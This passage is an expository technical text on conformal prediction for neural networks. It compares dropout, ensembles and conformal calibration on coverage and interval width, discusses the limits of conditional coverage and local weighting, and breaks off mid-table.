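Once all the methods cover 90%, their interval widths can be compared directly. On the crime data, the conformalised point predictor's intervals were 2.02 standard deviations wide, compared with 1.60 for conformalised dropout with predicted noise. The dropout network's uncertainty estimates therefore narrowed the intervals by about a fifth. On data about blog comments, conformalised quantile regression more than halved the width, from 0.58 to 0.27.

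The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On the power-plant data, the point predictor's intervals were 0.75 wide, and the best conformalised network method reduced this only to 0.73. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.66 because its predictions were more accurate, even though it used the same margin for every input. A better predictor may therefore narrow the intervals more than a better measure of uncertainty would.

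Dewolf and colleagues also suggest comparing interval widths with that of a baseline interval that ignores the inputs and runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all outcomes. On data from a study of pupils' achievement, the baseline interval was 3.24 wide. The conformalised methods gave widths of 3.01 to 3.10, at most 7% narrower. All of these methods passed the coverage test, but their intervals gave little information about individual pupils.

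Conformalising also did not fix the widest intervals. In the datasets of blog and Facebook comments, a few posts had far more comments than the rest. The deep ensemble and the dropout network with predicted noise covered 96–97% of outcomes, but their intervals were on average about 100 times as wide as those of other methods. After the conformal step, coverage was 90%, but the ensemble's average widths were still too large for the researchers to report. Leaving out the predicted noise fixed the widths but made coverage too low. The researchers also consider that a huge interval may be a sensible response to an unusual post about which the network has almost no information.

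### How much of the poor coverage came from missing noise

Kompa and colleagues judged ensembles and dropout more harshly, based on nine regression datasets with a nominal level of 95%. They chose each network's settings by prediction error, as practitioners normally do, so they did not tune for good coverage. The table summarises the results by dataset from the study's appendix, again with widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

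| Method | Average coverage | Lowest to highest dataset | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 94% | 90–96% | 2.2 |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 89–100% | 1.9 |
| Variational inference | 96% | 91–98% | 1.6 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 96% | 86–99% | 1.3 |
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 63% | 39–92% | 0.5 |
| Dropout | 60% | 36–92% | 0.8 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 18% | 9–27% | 0.2 |

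The last-layer methods treat only the final layer of weights as uncertain. With variational inference, this gave the narrowest intervals of any method that averaged at least 95% coverage. With dropout, it removed most of the spread in the predictions.

The researchers attribute the poor coverage of ensembles and dropout to over-confidence. But the intervals for both methods left out the noise term. Dropout's intervals came from the middle 95% of 200 predictions. For the Gaussian process and variational inference, the researchers used a variance for the prediction, which probably included noise, because the intervals on the power-plant data were about as wide as linear regression's. The ranking therefore reflects how the researchers built the intervals as well as differences between the methods.

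Dewolf and colleagues used three of the same datasets and ran dropout both with and without predicted noise, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations.

| Intervals | Nominal level | Power plant | Concrete strength | Ship propulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-network ensemble, spread only | 95% | 40% | 59% | 80% |
| Dropout, spread only (Kompa and colleagues) | 95% | 43% | 73% | 92% |
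| Dropout, spread only (Dewolf and colleagues) | 90% | 35% | 58% | 96% |
| Dropout with predicted noise | 90% | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| Five-network ensemble with predicted noise | 90% | 94% | 93% | 99% |

On the power-plant data, both of Dewolf and colleagues' dropout networks explained 94.5% of the variation in outcomes, so a difference in accuracy can't account for the jump in coverage from 35% to 94%. The remaining 5.5% of the variation corresponds to a typical error of 0.23 standard deviations, but the spread-only intervals were 0.20 wide. If errors are normal, such intervals should cover about 34% of outcomes, close to the 35% observed. Their width implies a typical error of only 0.06, so the spread of the dropout predictions accounted for about 7% of the error variance.

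Missing noise therefore explains most of the shortfall on the power-plant and concrete data. It can't explain why the ensemble covered only 80% of outcomes on the ship-propulsion data, because those outcomes are almost exactly predictable. A Gaussian process covered nearly all of them with intervals little more than half as wide as the ensemble's. The ensemble's networks probably made similar errors, so the spread of their predictions did not reflect those errors.

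Adding the noise term did not produce calibrated intervals either. At a nominal level of 90%, both methods averaged 94% coverage over the ten datasets. One likely reason is that the intervals count some of the error in the mean twice, because the learned noise variance already includes it. Both methods had coverage above 90% on most datasets but below 90% on the smallest one.

### Image classification, with and without shift

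Ensembles and dropout performed much better in the image-classification part of the study by Kompa and colleagues. This fits the noise explanation, because class probabilities already express noise. The researchers used predictions from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. They also tested distorted copies, with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling adjusts an ordinary network's probabilities with a single factor fitted to held-out data. In the table, the nominal level is 95%, and the numbers in brackets are the average number of labels in a set.

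| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distorted | ImageNet | ImageNet, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96% (1.3) | 82% (1.8) | 95% (11) | 85% (81) |
| Temperature scaling | 99% (1.6) | 90% (2.6) | 96% (15) | 88% (105) |
| Dropout | 99% (1.6) | 89% (2.3) | 96% (13) | 86% (88) |
| Ensemble | 99% (1.5) | 91% (2.4) | 97% (13) | 92% (105) |

On undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs, the ordinary network's prediction sets were the smallest and still contained the correct label more than 95% of the time. The ensemble had higher coverage than the 95% target required, and its sets were larger. A fair ranking would first use conformal inference to adjust both methods to 95% coverage. The study did not do this, but the researchers suggest combining conformal inference with these methods in future work.

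Distortion changed the ranking of the methods. All of them gave larger sets for distorted photographs, but not large enough to keep coverage at 95%. The ensemble came closest. On ImageNet, its average set grew by about 90 labels, yet its coverage still fell by five percentage points, compared with ten for the ordinary network.

The results were worse for handwritten digits. When the researchers rotated the MNIST images by 15 to 180 degrees, an ordinary network's sets contained the right digit only 47% of the time on average. Variational inference reached 71%, but its sets held almost five of the ten digits. Coverage rose again beyond about 120 degrees, probably because digits such as 0 and 8 look the same upside down.

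The growing sets can still serve as a warning. When the researchers moved the digits sideways instead, the size of the variational sets had a correlation of 0.9 with the distance moved. An operator could therefore detect a change in the data from the average set size, without waiting for the true labels. These experiments don't show that conformal inference would have kept its coverage, since distorted images also break its guarantee.

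### Dropout before and after a conformal correction

More recent studies have run dropout and conformal inference on the same networks. Doyle (2025), in *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, studied networks that estimate how much a treatment would change one person's outcome. A twin network has a shared first part, the encoder, followed by separate parts that predict the outcome with and without treatment. Doyle generated three artificial datasets with known treatment effects and made 1,000 dropout predictions per case.

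On two of these datasets, the raw dropout intervals had calibration errors of 0.104 and 0.130. A conformal correction on held-out data reduced these to 0.005 and 0.022. The twin networks learned to predict an outcome but not its noise, so missing noise may again account for part of the original error. Doyle doesn't report the intervals' widths, so we can't tell whether the corrected intervals were more informative than a constant margin.

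In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) applied both approaches to two image networks, a version of VGG16 with 90 million trainable weights and GoogLeNet with six million. They used 70,000 small pictures of clothing, each labelled as one of ten types, such as shirt, coat or sneaker.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary | ECE, with 50 dropout predictions | Coverage of 95% conformal sets | Average labels per set |
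|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 version | 93.0% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 95% | 1.06 |
| GoogLeNet | 89.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 95% | 1.22 |

Dropout halved GoogLeNet's calibration error but hardly changed that of VGG16, which had overfitted its training data. The conformal sets reached 95% coverage for both networks. The less well calibrated network had the smaller sets, because it was more accurate and the conformal step corrected for its over-confidence.

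These results don't establish which approach is better, because Ruijs and colleagues judged dropout by ECE and conformal inference by coverage and set size. They point out that ECE doesn't apply to sets of labels. But the averaged dropout probabilities can also produce 95% sets, and measuring the coverage and size of those sets on the same 8,000 test pictures would have allowed a direct comparison.

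### A neural operator and its dependent pixels

Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, reports the largest gap between raw and conformal methods among the recent studies. A neural operator is a network that predicts a whole field of values from other fields. Chin's predicts the temperature across a computer chip from fields such as the heat sources and the material's conductivity. Chin trained it on 800 simulated chips and used 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each temperature field had 1,024 pixels (32 × 32).

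| Method | Share of pixels covered | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 50 predictions | 77.2% | 0.021 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 52.4% | 0.013 |
| Conformal, same margin everywhere | 88.9% | 0.019 |
| Conformal, margin proportional to dropout spread | 89.1% | 0.019 |

Chin compares all four results with a target of 90%. But the dropout and ensemble intervals extend two standard deviations on either side of the prediction, so their nominal level is about 95%. Their true shortfalls are therefore about five percentage points larger than this comparison suggests.

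Missing noise is an unlikely cause here, because the temperatures came from a numerical solver, which gives essentially the same answer for the same inputs. The remaining explanation is that the five networks made similar errors. If the errors were normally distributed, 52% coverage would mean that the networks disagreed by only about a third of their typical error. Chin concludes that reliable coverage needs many more networks, but adding networks would not reveal an error that they all share.

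The conformal results also need care, because Chin pools the errors from all the pixels and applies the coverage theorem as if they were independent draws. Neighbouring pixels have similar temperatures and similar errors, so the 204,800 calibration errors contain much less information than the same number of independent errors would. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of observed coverage would be 0.1 percentage points, and a result of 88.9% would be nearly ten standard deviations too low. If each chip counted as a single draw, the standard deviation would be 3.7 points, and 88.9% would be unremarkable. The actual standard deviation is somewhere between these two values, because errors vary within a chip as well as between chips.

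Chance variation between chips explains the shortfall better than the theorem Chin cites. That theorem limits how far average coverage can be above the nominal level, but Chin reads it as allowing coverage to be 1/(n + 1) below. Pooling also means the 90% refers to a typical pixel. It doesn't measure how often the intervals contain the chip's hottest point, which matters most to an engineer checking a safety limit.

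The reported widths are hard to reconcile with the coverage. The last method in the table multiplies the dropout spread by a single factor, chosen to raise coverage from 77% to about 90%. That factor should have widened the intervals, but their reported average width is 0.019, compared with 0.021 for dropout alone. Perhaps Chin measured the two widths differently. Until this is resolved, the table is reasonable evidence that the raw intervals were too narrow, but not that the conformal ones were more efficient.

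Conformal inference was clearly faster. With a constant margin, it took 2.1 milliseconds per prediction, the same as an ordinary prediction, while the ensemble took 10.5 milliseconds and dropout took 105.

### Useful information in intervals that fail

A failed coverage test shows that a method's intervals have the wrong size. The method may still give wider intervals to harder inputs, and a conformal step can then correct the size without changing which inputs get the wider intervals.

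Suppose half the inputs are easy, with normal errors of standard deviation 2, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 4. A method that estimates these standard deviations as 0.5 and 1 is over-confident, and its 90% intervals cover only 32% of outcomes in both groups. But it correctly assigns more uncertainty to the hard inputs, and multiplying every width by four makes it calibrated in both groups. The table compares this method with one that assigns the same uncertainty to every input and one that assigns more uncertainty to the easy inputs. Each method's intervals are scaled by a single factor so that average coverage is 90%.

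| Stated uncertainty, easy and hard | Width, easy and hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 6.6 and 13.2 | 90% | 90% | 9.9 |
| 1 and 1 | 10.5 and 10.5 | 99% | 81% | 10.5 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 20.5 and 10.3 | 100% | 80% | 15.4 |

Dewolf and colleagues carried out a real version of this test when they conformalised the spread-only dropout intervals that had performed so badly. On the crime data, the raw intervals covered 55% of outcomes, but after correction they were 11% narrower than the point predictor's intervals. On the blog data they were 25% narrower. On the power-plant and pupil-achievement data there was no difference in width, and on the concrete data they were about 5% wider. Raw coverage was a poor guide to whether the corrected intervals would be narrower, since the raw intervals covered more outcomes on the concrete data than on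 the crime data.

A more direct check is the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error, which is 1 if both rank the inputs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. Even perfect uncertainty estimates give a correlation well below 1, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. If the true standard deviations typically differ from their median by a factor of about 1.65, the best possible correlation is about 0.4.

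Doyle calculated this correlation for dropout and for an ensemble of five networks. The three artificial datasets differed in how strongly the mix of inputs had shifted.

| Shift | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Dropout ranked predictions by uncertainty moderately well on all three, including the two on which its raw calibration was poor. The ensemble's ranking was excellent under strong distribution shift and almost worthless otherwise. Doyle suggests that the five networks learned different functions where data were scarce but nearly the same function elsewhere, so their disagreement there did not track their errors.

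The location of the dropout in the network also mattered. Under strong shift, using dropout only in the encoder raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.53, while using it only in the later parts gave a correlation near zero. Among inputs with low encoder uncertainty, however, the uncertainty from the later parts had a correlation above 0.5 with the error under both strong and mild shift.

The clothing pictures give similar evidence for classification. Ruijs and colleagues measured how evenly the averaged dropout probabilities were spread over the ten labels. In both networks, the spread was more even for pictures the network got wrong than for those it got right. The difference was clearer for VGG16, even though dropout had barely improved its calibration. The measure also rose with the size of the conformal sets, but that is weaker evidence, because both come from the probabilities of similar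 networks and can be wrong about the same pictures.

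## Why local adaptation needs more calibration data

A single conformal margin suits a network whose errors are about equally large everywhere. Suppose instead that the power-plant network's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt in 90% of hours (the easy hours) and 3 megawatts in the hottest 10% (the hard hours). With plenty of calibration data, a single 90% margin settles near 1.93 megawatts for every hour. The table compares it with separate margins that fit each group exactly.

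| | One margin for all hours | Separate margins |
|---|---|---|
| Easy hours | ±1.93, 95% coverage | ±1.64, 90% coverage |
| Hard hours | ±1.93, 48% coverage | ±4.93, 90% coverage |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Average width | 3.86 | 3.95 |

The single margin looks slightly better on overall coverage and average width, but its intervals miss more than half of the outcomes in hot weather. Separate margins are clearly better for the operator, but the estimate of the larger one has to come from the hot hours alone, which make up only a tenth of the calibration data.

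### Calibrating each group separately

Vovk's remedy is to rank each new case only against calibration cases from its own group. Cases within a group are still exchangeable, so the rank argument applies there too, and coverage in each group is at least 90%. But a finite 90% interval now requires at least nine calibration cases from the same group. About 32% of random 100-hour calibration sets contain fewer than nine hard hours, in which case the intervals for hard hours are infinite.

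| Calibration hours | Expected hard hours | Chance of an infinite interval for hard hours | Chance that the largest hard error sets the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 10 | 32% | 67% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

When a calibration set has nine to 18 hard hours, the rule uses their largest error as the margin, and that error varies a lot from one set to another. With ten hard hours, the correct margin is 4.93 megawatts, but the rule's margin is below 3.8 for 10% of calibration sets and above 7.7 for another 10%. Coverage of the hard hours averages 91% but falls below 80% for 11% of calibration sets. Merging the two groups whenever one is too small would make the intervals finite again, but it would also bring back the 48% coverage.

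Larger groups avoid these problems. Vovk tested the method on 4,601 emails, with 999 of them for calibration and a nominal coverage level of 95%, and grouped them by label (spam or legitimate) rather than by input. Even the smaller group, spam, had about 390 calibration messages. To decide whether a label belongs in the prediction set, the method compares the message only with calibration messages that have that label. With one shared threshold, the sets missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate messages and 9.1% of spam, on average over eight random splits of the data. Separate thresholds brought these rates to 5.1% and 5.2%, and the share of sets containing both labels rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%.

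Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 calibration points in a typical group. Getting that many hard hours takes about 1,000 calibration hours in total. Even then, by the Beta law, coverage on the hard hours would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

Each further division makes the groups smaller. In the email data, the error rate with the shared threshold also differed between messages with few dollar signs (6.7%) and many (2.9%). Equal coverage for both labels at both frequencies of dollar signs would require four groups instead of two.

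### Why no method can cover every input

If we kept dividing the hours into narrower temperature ranges, we would eventually want 90% coverage at each exact temperature. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible data distribution, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

A dataset usually contains no examples from a small enough range of inputs, so it can't show how much outcomes vary there. If only one hour in 10,000 falls within a narrow band of temperatures, a dataset of 100 hours has a 99% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰) of containing none from that band. Suppose a second plant is identical to the first, except that inside the band its output varies evenly over a range of 1,000 megawatts either side of the prediction. Data from the two plants would nearly always look the same, so a method would give both the same intervals. An interval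 of ±4.93 megawatts that works at the first plant would cover only 0.5% of outcomes in the band at the second. A method with 90% coverage at every input must work at both plants. The range at the second plant could also be a million megawatts, so no finite interval is long enough to guarantee that coverage.

Vovk's theorem applies to any input value that has zero probability of occurring exactly, such as a precise temperature. If a method covers 90% of outcomes at every input for every distribution, its prediction set at almost all such values is infinitely long with probability at least 90%. The probability need not be 100%, because a method can meet the requirement by randomly returning every possible outcome 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%. For labels, each possible label must be in the set with probability at least 90%, so a set for handwritten digits would contain at least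 nine of the ten digits on average. In Lei and Wasserman's version of the theorem, interval lengths have no upper limit in any neighbourhood of such an input. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), later work proved similar results for intervals that should contain the conditional mean or median rather than the next outcome.

The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur. If the network's only input were a label, "easy" or "hard", calibrating each group separately would give coverage at each input. The theorem also does not apply under stronger assumptions about the data. For example, Vovk cites useful intervals with conditional coverage under a linear model with normal errors. Lei and Wasserman divide the range of inputs into small cells and calibrate in each, which guarantees coverage averaged over a cell. If outcomes change smoothly with the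 input, and the cells shrink slowly enough as data accumulate, coverage at individual inputs approaches the nominal level. But this result is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how close coverage comes to that level with a particular dataset.

### The cost of covering every sizeable region

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a guarantee that a method covers 1 − α of outcomes in every region of inputs that has probability at least δ. This is weaker than guaranteeing the same coverage at every input. With α = δ = 0.1, it means 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all hours.

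A crude way to guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α in every region of probability at least δ is to raise marginal coverage to 1 − αδ. The overall miss rate is then at most αδ, so even if every miss falls in one region of probability δ, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. For α = δ = 0.1, the required marginal coverage is 99%.

In the power-plant example, a single 99% margin is 4.93 megawatts, because at that width nearly all the misses occur in the hard hours. Those hours have the promised 90% coverage. But the easy hours get the same margin, which is three times as wide as they need, and their coverage is almost 100%.

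Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better when inputs vary continuously. Any method that keeps the promise has an average width of at least

the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

where L(p) is the shortest average width with which someone who knew the true distribution could reach marginal coverage p. Values of c below 1 correspond to returning an empty set at random in some cases, which does not help here. The bound is then L(0.99), or about 6.1 megawatts in the example, compared with 3.95 for separate margins at 90%.

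The guarantee is this demanding because it applies to arbitrary regions. Exact temperatures never repeat, so some scattered set of temperatures contains exactly the hours with the most extreme 10% of outcomes. The method can't distinguish this set from any other region, so it has to cover 90% of those extreme outcomes too. It can therefore miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of all outcomes.

### Guarantees for groups and functions chosen in advance

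Limiting the coverage guarantee to a list of regions makes it practical again. Barber and colleagues give a method for regions that may overlap. It calculates a margin for every listed region that contains the new input and has enough calibration points, then uses the widest. If the list contains "all hours" and "hard hours", a hard hour gets the larger of ±1.93 and ±4.93, while an easy hour gets ±1.93. Coverage is at least 90% in both listed regions, but easy hours still have 95% coverage, which is more than they need, and the average width is 4.46 instead of 3.95.

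How long the list can be depends on its complexity, measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the regions can divide into two sets in every possible way. For all balls in a space of d inputs, it is d + 1. If the VC dimension is much smaller than δn/log²(n), where n is the number of calibration points, the method's intervals are nearly as short as this kind of construction allows. If it is at least 2N + 2, where N is the total number of labelled cases, the bound for arbitrary regions applies again, though Barber and colleagues prove this for a slightly stronger form of the promise. With 100 labelled cases and 201 or more continuous inputs, promising coverage in every ball of probability δ therefore allows no shorter intervals than promising it in every region of that probability.

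Gibbs and colleagues generalised the idea from regions to functions in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). According to the summary in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), their method applies quantile regression to the calibration scores, with the new case included, and guarantees coverage over a class of groups or changes in the input mix that the user specifies. The margin is a weighted sum of chosen functions of the input. If one function marks hard hours and another marks night hours, the margin for a hot night reflects both, and each group keeps its coverage even though the groups overlap.

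How useful the guarantee is depends on which functions are chosen. If they are only a constant and the temperature, the margin has to follow a straight line, which cannot match a sudden jump in the size of errors in the hottest 10% of hours. Coverage in those hours could then still be too low. Adding a function that picks out those hours solves this, but there must still be enough calibration points from them. For groups that don't overlap, the method amounts to calibrating each group separately.

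### Weighting calibration points by distance

Fixed groups treat two hours on either side of a boundary as unrelated. An alternative is to let every calibration point contribute to every margin, with more weight for points close to the new input. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, developed this approach. A function H(x, x′) measures closeness, for example by falling smoothly with distance or by being 1 within a distance h and 0 beyond it. The weight of calibration point i for a new input x is

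wᵢ = H(xᵢ, x) / (H(x, x) + Σⱼ H(xⱼ, x))

The new input also has a weight, H(x, x) divided by the same total. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The margin is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. The margin is finite only if the calibration points together weigh at least nine times as much as the new input, which generalizes the nine-point rule.

Suppose we describe each hour by its temperature percentile, so that the hard hours lie between 90 and 100. The new hour is at 95, and we give equal weight to all calibration hours within h percentiles of it. The table shows how h affects the result with 100 calibration hours. The last two columns show the values that the margin and its coverage at this hour would approach with unlimited data.

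| Distance h | Expected hours within h | Chance of an infinite interval | Long-run margin | Long-run coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32% | ±4.93 | 90% |
| 10 | 15 | 3% | ±4.32 | 85% |
| 20 | 25 | below 0.01% | ±3.46 | 75% |
| No limit | 100 | 0% | ±1.93 | 48% |

A small neighbourhood contains relevant hours, but too few to set the margin reliably. Enlarging it provides enough hours, but many of them are easy to predict and lower the margin.

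Using the nominal level directly in the weighted ranking can also break marginal coverage, which ordinary conformal inference guarantees. If h is very small, most intervals are infinite and coverage is too high. Guan also gives an example in which coverage is far too low. In it, 31% of inputs are at a central point, where the error is always zero, and the rest are spread evenly over 20 outer points, where errors vary. Each outer point has only itself and the centre in its neighbourhood. The centre's zero errors make up 90% of the weight there, so the 90% margin is zero. The intervals at the outer points therefore miss essentially every outcome, and overall coverage is 31%.

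Guan's correction centres a neighbourhood on each of the n calibration points and on the new case, then sets the level to the lowest value at which at least 90% of these n + 1 cases fall within their local margins. This restores marginal coverage for any distribution. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration points and a nominal level of 95%, the standard deviation of the outcomes fell gradually from 1 in the middle of the input range, then jumped to 2 in the outer 10%. A quantile-regression network performed poorly in those outer regions. Local weighting shortened the average interval for this network and for a constant prediction.

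Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, avoid the correction by adding randomness. Their method draws a random centre close to the new input, then weights both the calibration points and the new case by their distance from that centre. Given the centre, the new input has exactly the distribution that the weights describe, so marginal coverage follows from a weighted form of the rank argument. The method also gives approximate coverage for sufficiently large neighbourhoods.

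The drawback is that the same hour can get different intervals. For an easy hour at percentile 89 with h = 5, a random centre of 85 gives a neighbourhood of only easy hours, and the margin settles at 1.64 megawatts. If the centre is 93, four-fifths of the neighbourhood is hard, and the margin settles at 4.60 megawatts. An operator who ran the method twice could see the interval nearly triple in width with the same weather and calibration data.

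### How the number of inputs makes it worse

A neighbourhood based on temperature alone has one dimension, but most networks have many inputs. Dividing each input into ten ranges, a simple version of Lei and Wasserman's cells, gives ten cells for one input, 1,000 for three and a million for six. At nine calibration points per cell, that requires at least 90, 9,000 and nine million points respectively, and more if the points are unevenly spread across the cells.

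Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, calculated how the best neighbourhood depends on the number of inputs for Hore and Barber's method. Apart from constants and logarithms, the gap between the coverage at an input and the nominal level is at most about

h^β + 1/√(n h^d)

Here n is the number of calibration points, d the number of inputs and h the radius of the neighbourhood. The exponent β, at most 1, describes how smoothly the distribution of the errors changes with the input. The first term is the error from including inputs of different difficulty. The second is the error from having too few points, since a neighbourhood of radius h contains roughly n h^d of them. Increasing h raises the first term and lowers the second. They are equal when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which makes the gap about n^(−β/(2β+d)).

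The table applies these formulas to 1,000 calibration points with β = 1 and every input scaled to between 0 and 1. It leaves out the constants, so the trend matters more than the individual values.

| Inputs d | Best radius h | Points in the neighbourhood | Increase in calibration data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 100 | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.18 | 32 | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.37 | 7 | 128 times |
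| 10 | 0.56 | 3 | 4,096 times |

With five inputs, even the best neighbourhood extends over a third of the range in each direction, so it is hardly local, and it still contains too few points for a finite 90% interval. In contrast, quadrupling the calibration data halves the variation in marginal coverage, whatever the number of inputs.

Conrad and colleagues checked the formula by simulation, with 300 calibration sets at each size. For β = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the gap shrank in proportion to n to the power −0.29, −0.32 and −0.33, close to the predicted −0.25, −0.30 and −0.33. These simulations had a single input, so only the mathematics supports the effect of dimension. The theory assumes that difficulty changes smoothly, but in the power-plant example it jumps at percentile 90, and any neighbourhood that crosses the boundary mixes the two groups.

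One response is to measure distance in fewer dimensions. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2021), in *Locally Valid and Discriminative Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning Models*, remove the last layer of a trained network and use the remaining layers to turn each input into a shorter list of numbers. They then learn a distance between these lists that lets a weighted average of nearby outcomes predict each training outcome well, and use this distance to weight the held-out errors. The method doesn't require retraining the network. Where calibration data are scarce, the intervals become infinitely wide, which Lin and colleagues regard as the desired behaviour.

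This reduces the number of dimensions, but the learned distance groups inputs with similar outcomes, and their errors may differ in size. An hour that is easy to predict and one that is hard could count as close neighbours if they have the same expected output. Lin and colleagues also use the nominal level without Guan's correction, and their theorem guarantees coverage only for the outcome of a second case, drawn at random from the neighbourhood of the new input. In Guan's example with the central point, a second case drawn from near an outer point would usually be at the centre, where the interval is right. The guarantee would therefore hold even though the intervals miss nearly every outcome at the outer points.

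Conrad and colleagues' analysis also suggests a way to avoid using neighbourhoods. If the score already accounts for difficulty, for example because the network's own spread scales each error correctly, the same threshold is right for every input. The first term of the formula then disappears, and all n calibration points can be used to set one margin.

### Interval widths that depend on the calibration set

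Width varies between calibration sets as well as coverage. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, measure this by set stability, the variance, over calibration sets, of the average width across new inputs:

set stability = Var( E[ width of C(X) | calibration data ] )

Lower values are better. This measure differs from interval stability, which guards against random empty intervals and is calculated by rerunning the method on the same calibration data.

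The power-plant example shows why local methods do badly on this measure. With 100 calibration hours, the single margin is between about 1.7 and 2.3 megawatts for the middle 80% of calibration sets. The hard hours' own margin, based on ten errors, is between 3.8 and 7.7 megawatts. Infinite intervals make the problem worse. About a third of 100-hour calibration sets give the hard hours an infinite margin, which makes the average width infinite.

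Min and colleagues propose to stabilise the widths with two other kinds of data, which are labelled cases from a related task and unlabelled inputs from the task at hand. Suppose the engineer has 100 labelled hours from a new plant, years of labelled hours from an older one, and plenty of weather records from the new site. The procedure has these steps:

1. Use the older plant's data to estimate how the distribution of errors depends on the weather.
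2. Average this estimate over the new site's weather records to predict the overall distribution of errors there.
3. Adjust the estimate so that the prediction agrees better with the 100 errors measured at the new plant.
4. Take the margin from the adjusted distribution.

A tuning parameter controls the third step. At one extreme the margin is the ordinary conformal one, and at the other it depends entirely on the older plant's data. Skipping the adjustment can seriously reduce coverage, because any error in the first estimate carries over directly into the margin. On real datasets, Min and colleagues found that the procedure gave more stable widths than standard conformal methods, especially for methods with local weighting. But the engineer loses part of the conformal guarantee, because coverage now depends partly on how similar the two plants are.

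### Guarantees for a small calibration set

When no related data exist, a more informative guarantee can at least show how reliable a small group's interval is. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) study neural networks that replace computationally intensive engineering simulations. An aircraft designer may want a separate error estimate for each part of the aircraft, but some parts have very few simulated points. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a probabilistic guarantee about the coverage of the one predictor in use, rather than about average coverage. For large calibration sets, it agrees with the standard guarantee.

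The Beta law implies that if the margin is the largest of K errors, its coverage is below c with probability c^K. The table applies this formula to the hard hours.

| Hard hours K | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Coverage the engineer can be 90% sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 77% |
| 15 | 94% | 21% | 86% |
| 22 | 96% | 10% | 90% |

With nine hard hours, an interval that has 90% coverage on average can also be described as probably having at least 77% coverage, which is more useful to an operator who has to rely on it. To be 90% sure of 90% coverage, the engineer needs 22 hard hours, or about 220 calibration hours in all, and has to use the largest error instead of the second largest, which the standard rule would use.

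The method of calculation matters for samples this small. Vovk gives a simple formula for the same kind of guarantee. To be sure, except with probability η, that the miss rate is at most α, the engineer calibrates at the stricter miss rate

α − √(−ln η / (2n))

For α = η = 0.1, this is positive only with more than 115 calibration points, so with 22 points the formula wrongly implies that no finite interval meets the requirement. Vovk calls the formula "somewhat crude" and also gives the exact binomial version, which gives the figure of 22.

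Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, reach similar conclusions with a Bayesian argument. They treat as unknown the share of future errors falling between each pair of neighbouring calibration errors, and derive a probability distribution for the future miss rate, not only its average. If the largest of ten errors sets the margin, there is a 35% chance that it will miss more than 10% of outcomes, the same as under the Beta law. The argument also extends to losses other than a simple miss, provided they have a known maximum.

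## Taking local width from the network

Calibrating each kind of input separately needs a lot of data because each margin comes from only part of the calibration set. A network can instead learn which inputs are hard from the training set, which is usually much larger. The whole calibration set can then be used to estimate a single scaling factor for the widths. Ensembles, dropout networks and approximate Bayesian networks already attach an uncertainty to each input, so conformal inference can take these uncertainties as relative widths and scale them to reach the desired coverage.

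The simplest way to combine them is to divide each error by the uncertainty σ(x) at that input:

score = |y − f(x)| / σ(x)

interval = f(x) ± q σ(x)

The factor q comes from the usual ranking of the calibration scores. *Conformal Prediction* explains that if two cases have the same error, the one where we expected better accuracy is more unusual. The rank argument still holds if we fix σ before calculating the calibration scores, so marginal coverage is at least 90% even if σ is useless for predicting the size of the error.

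In the power-plant example, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 megawatt in easy hours and 3 megawatts in the hottest tenth of hours. The table shows what happens, given plenty of calibration data, when the network gets this pattern right or wrong.

| σ in easy and hard hours | Factor q | Margins | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Mean half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 1.645 | ±1.64 and ±4.93 | 90% | 90% | 1.97 |
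| 1 and 2 | 1.73 | ±1.73 and ±3.46 | 92% | 75% | 1.90 |
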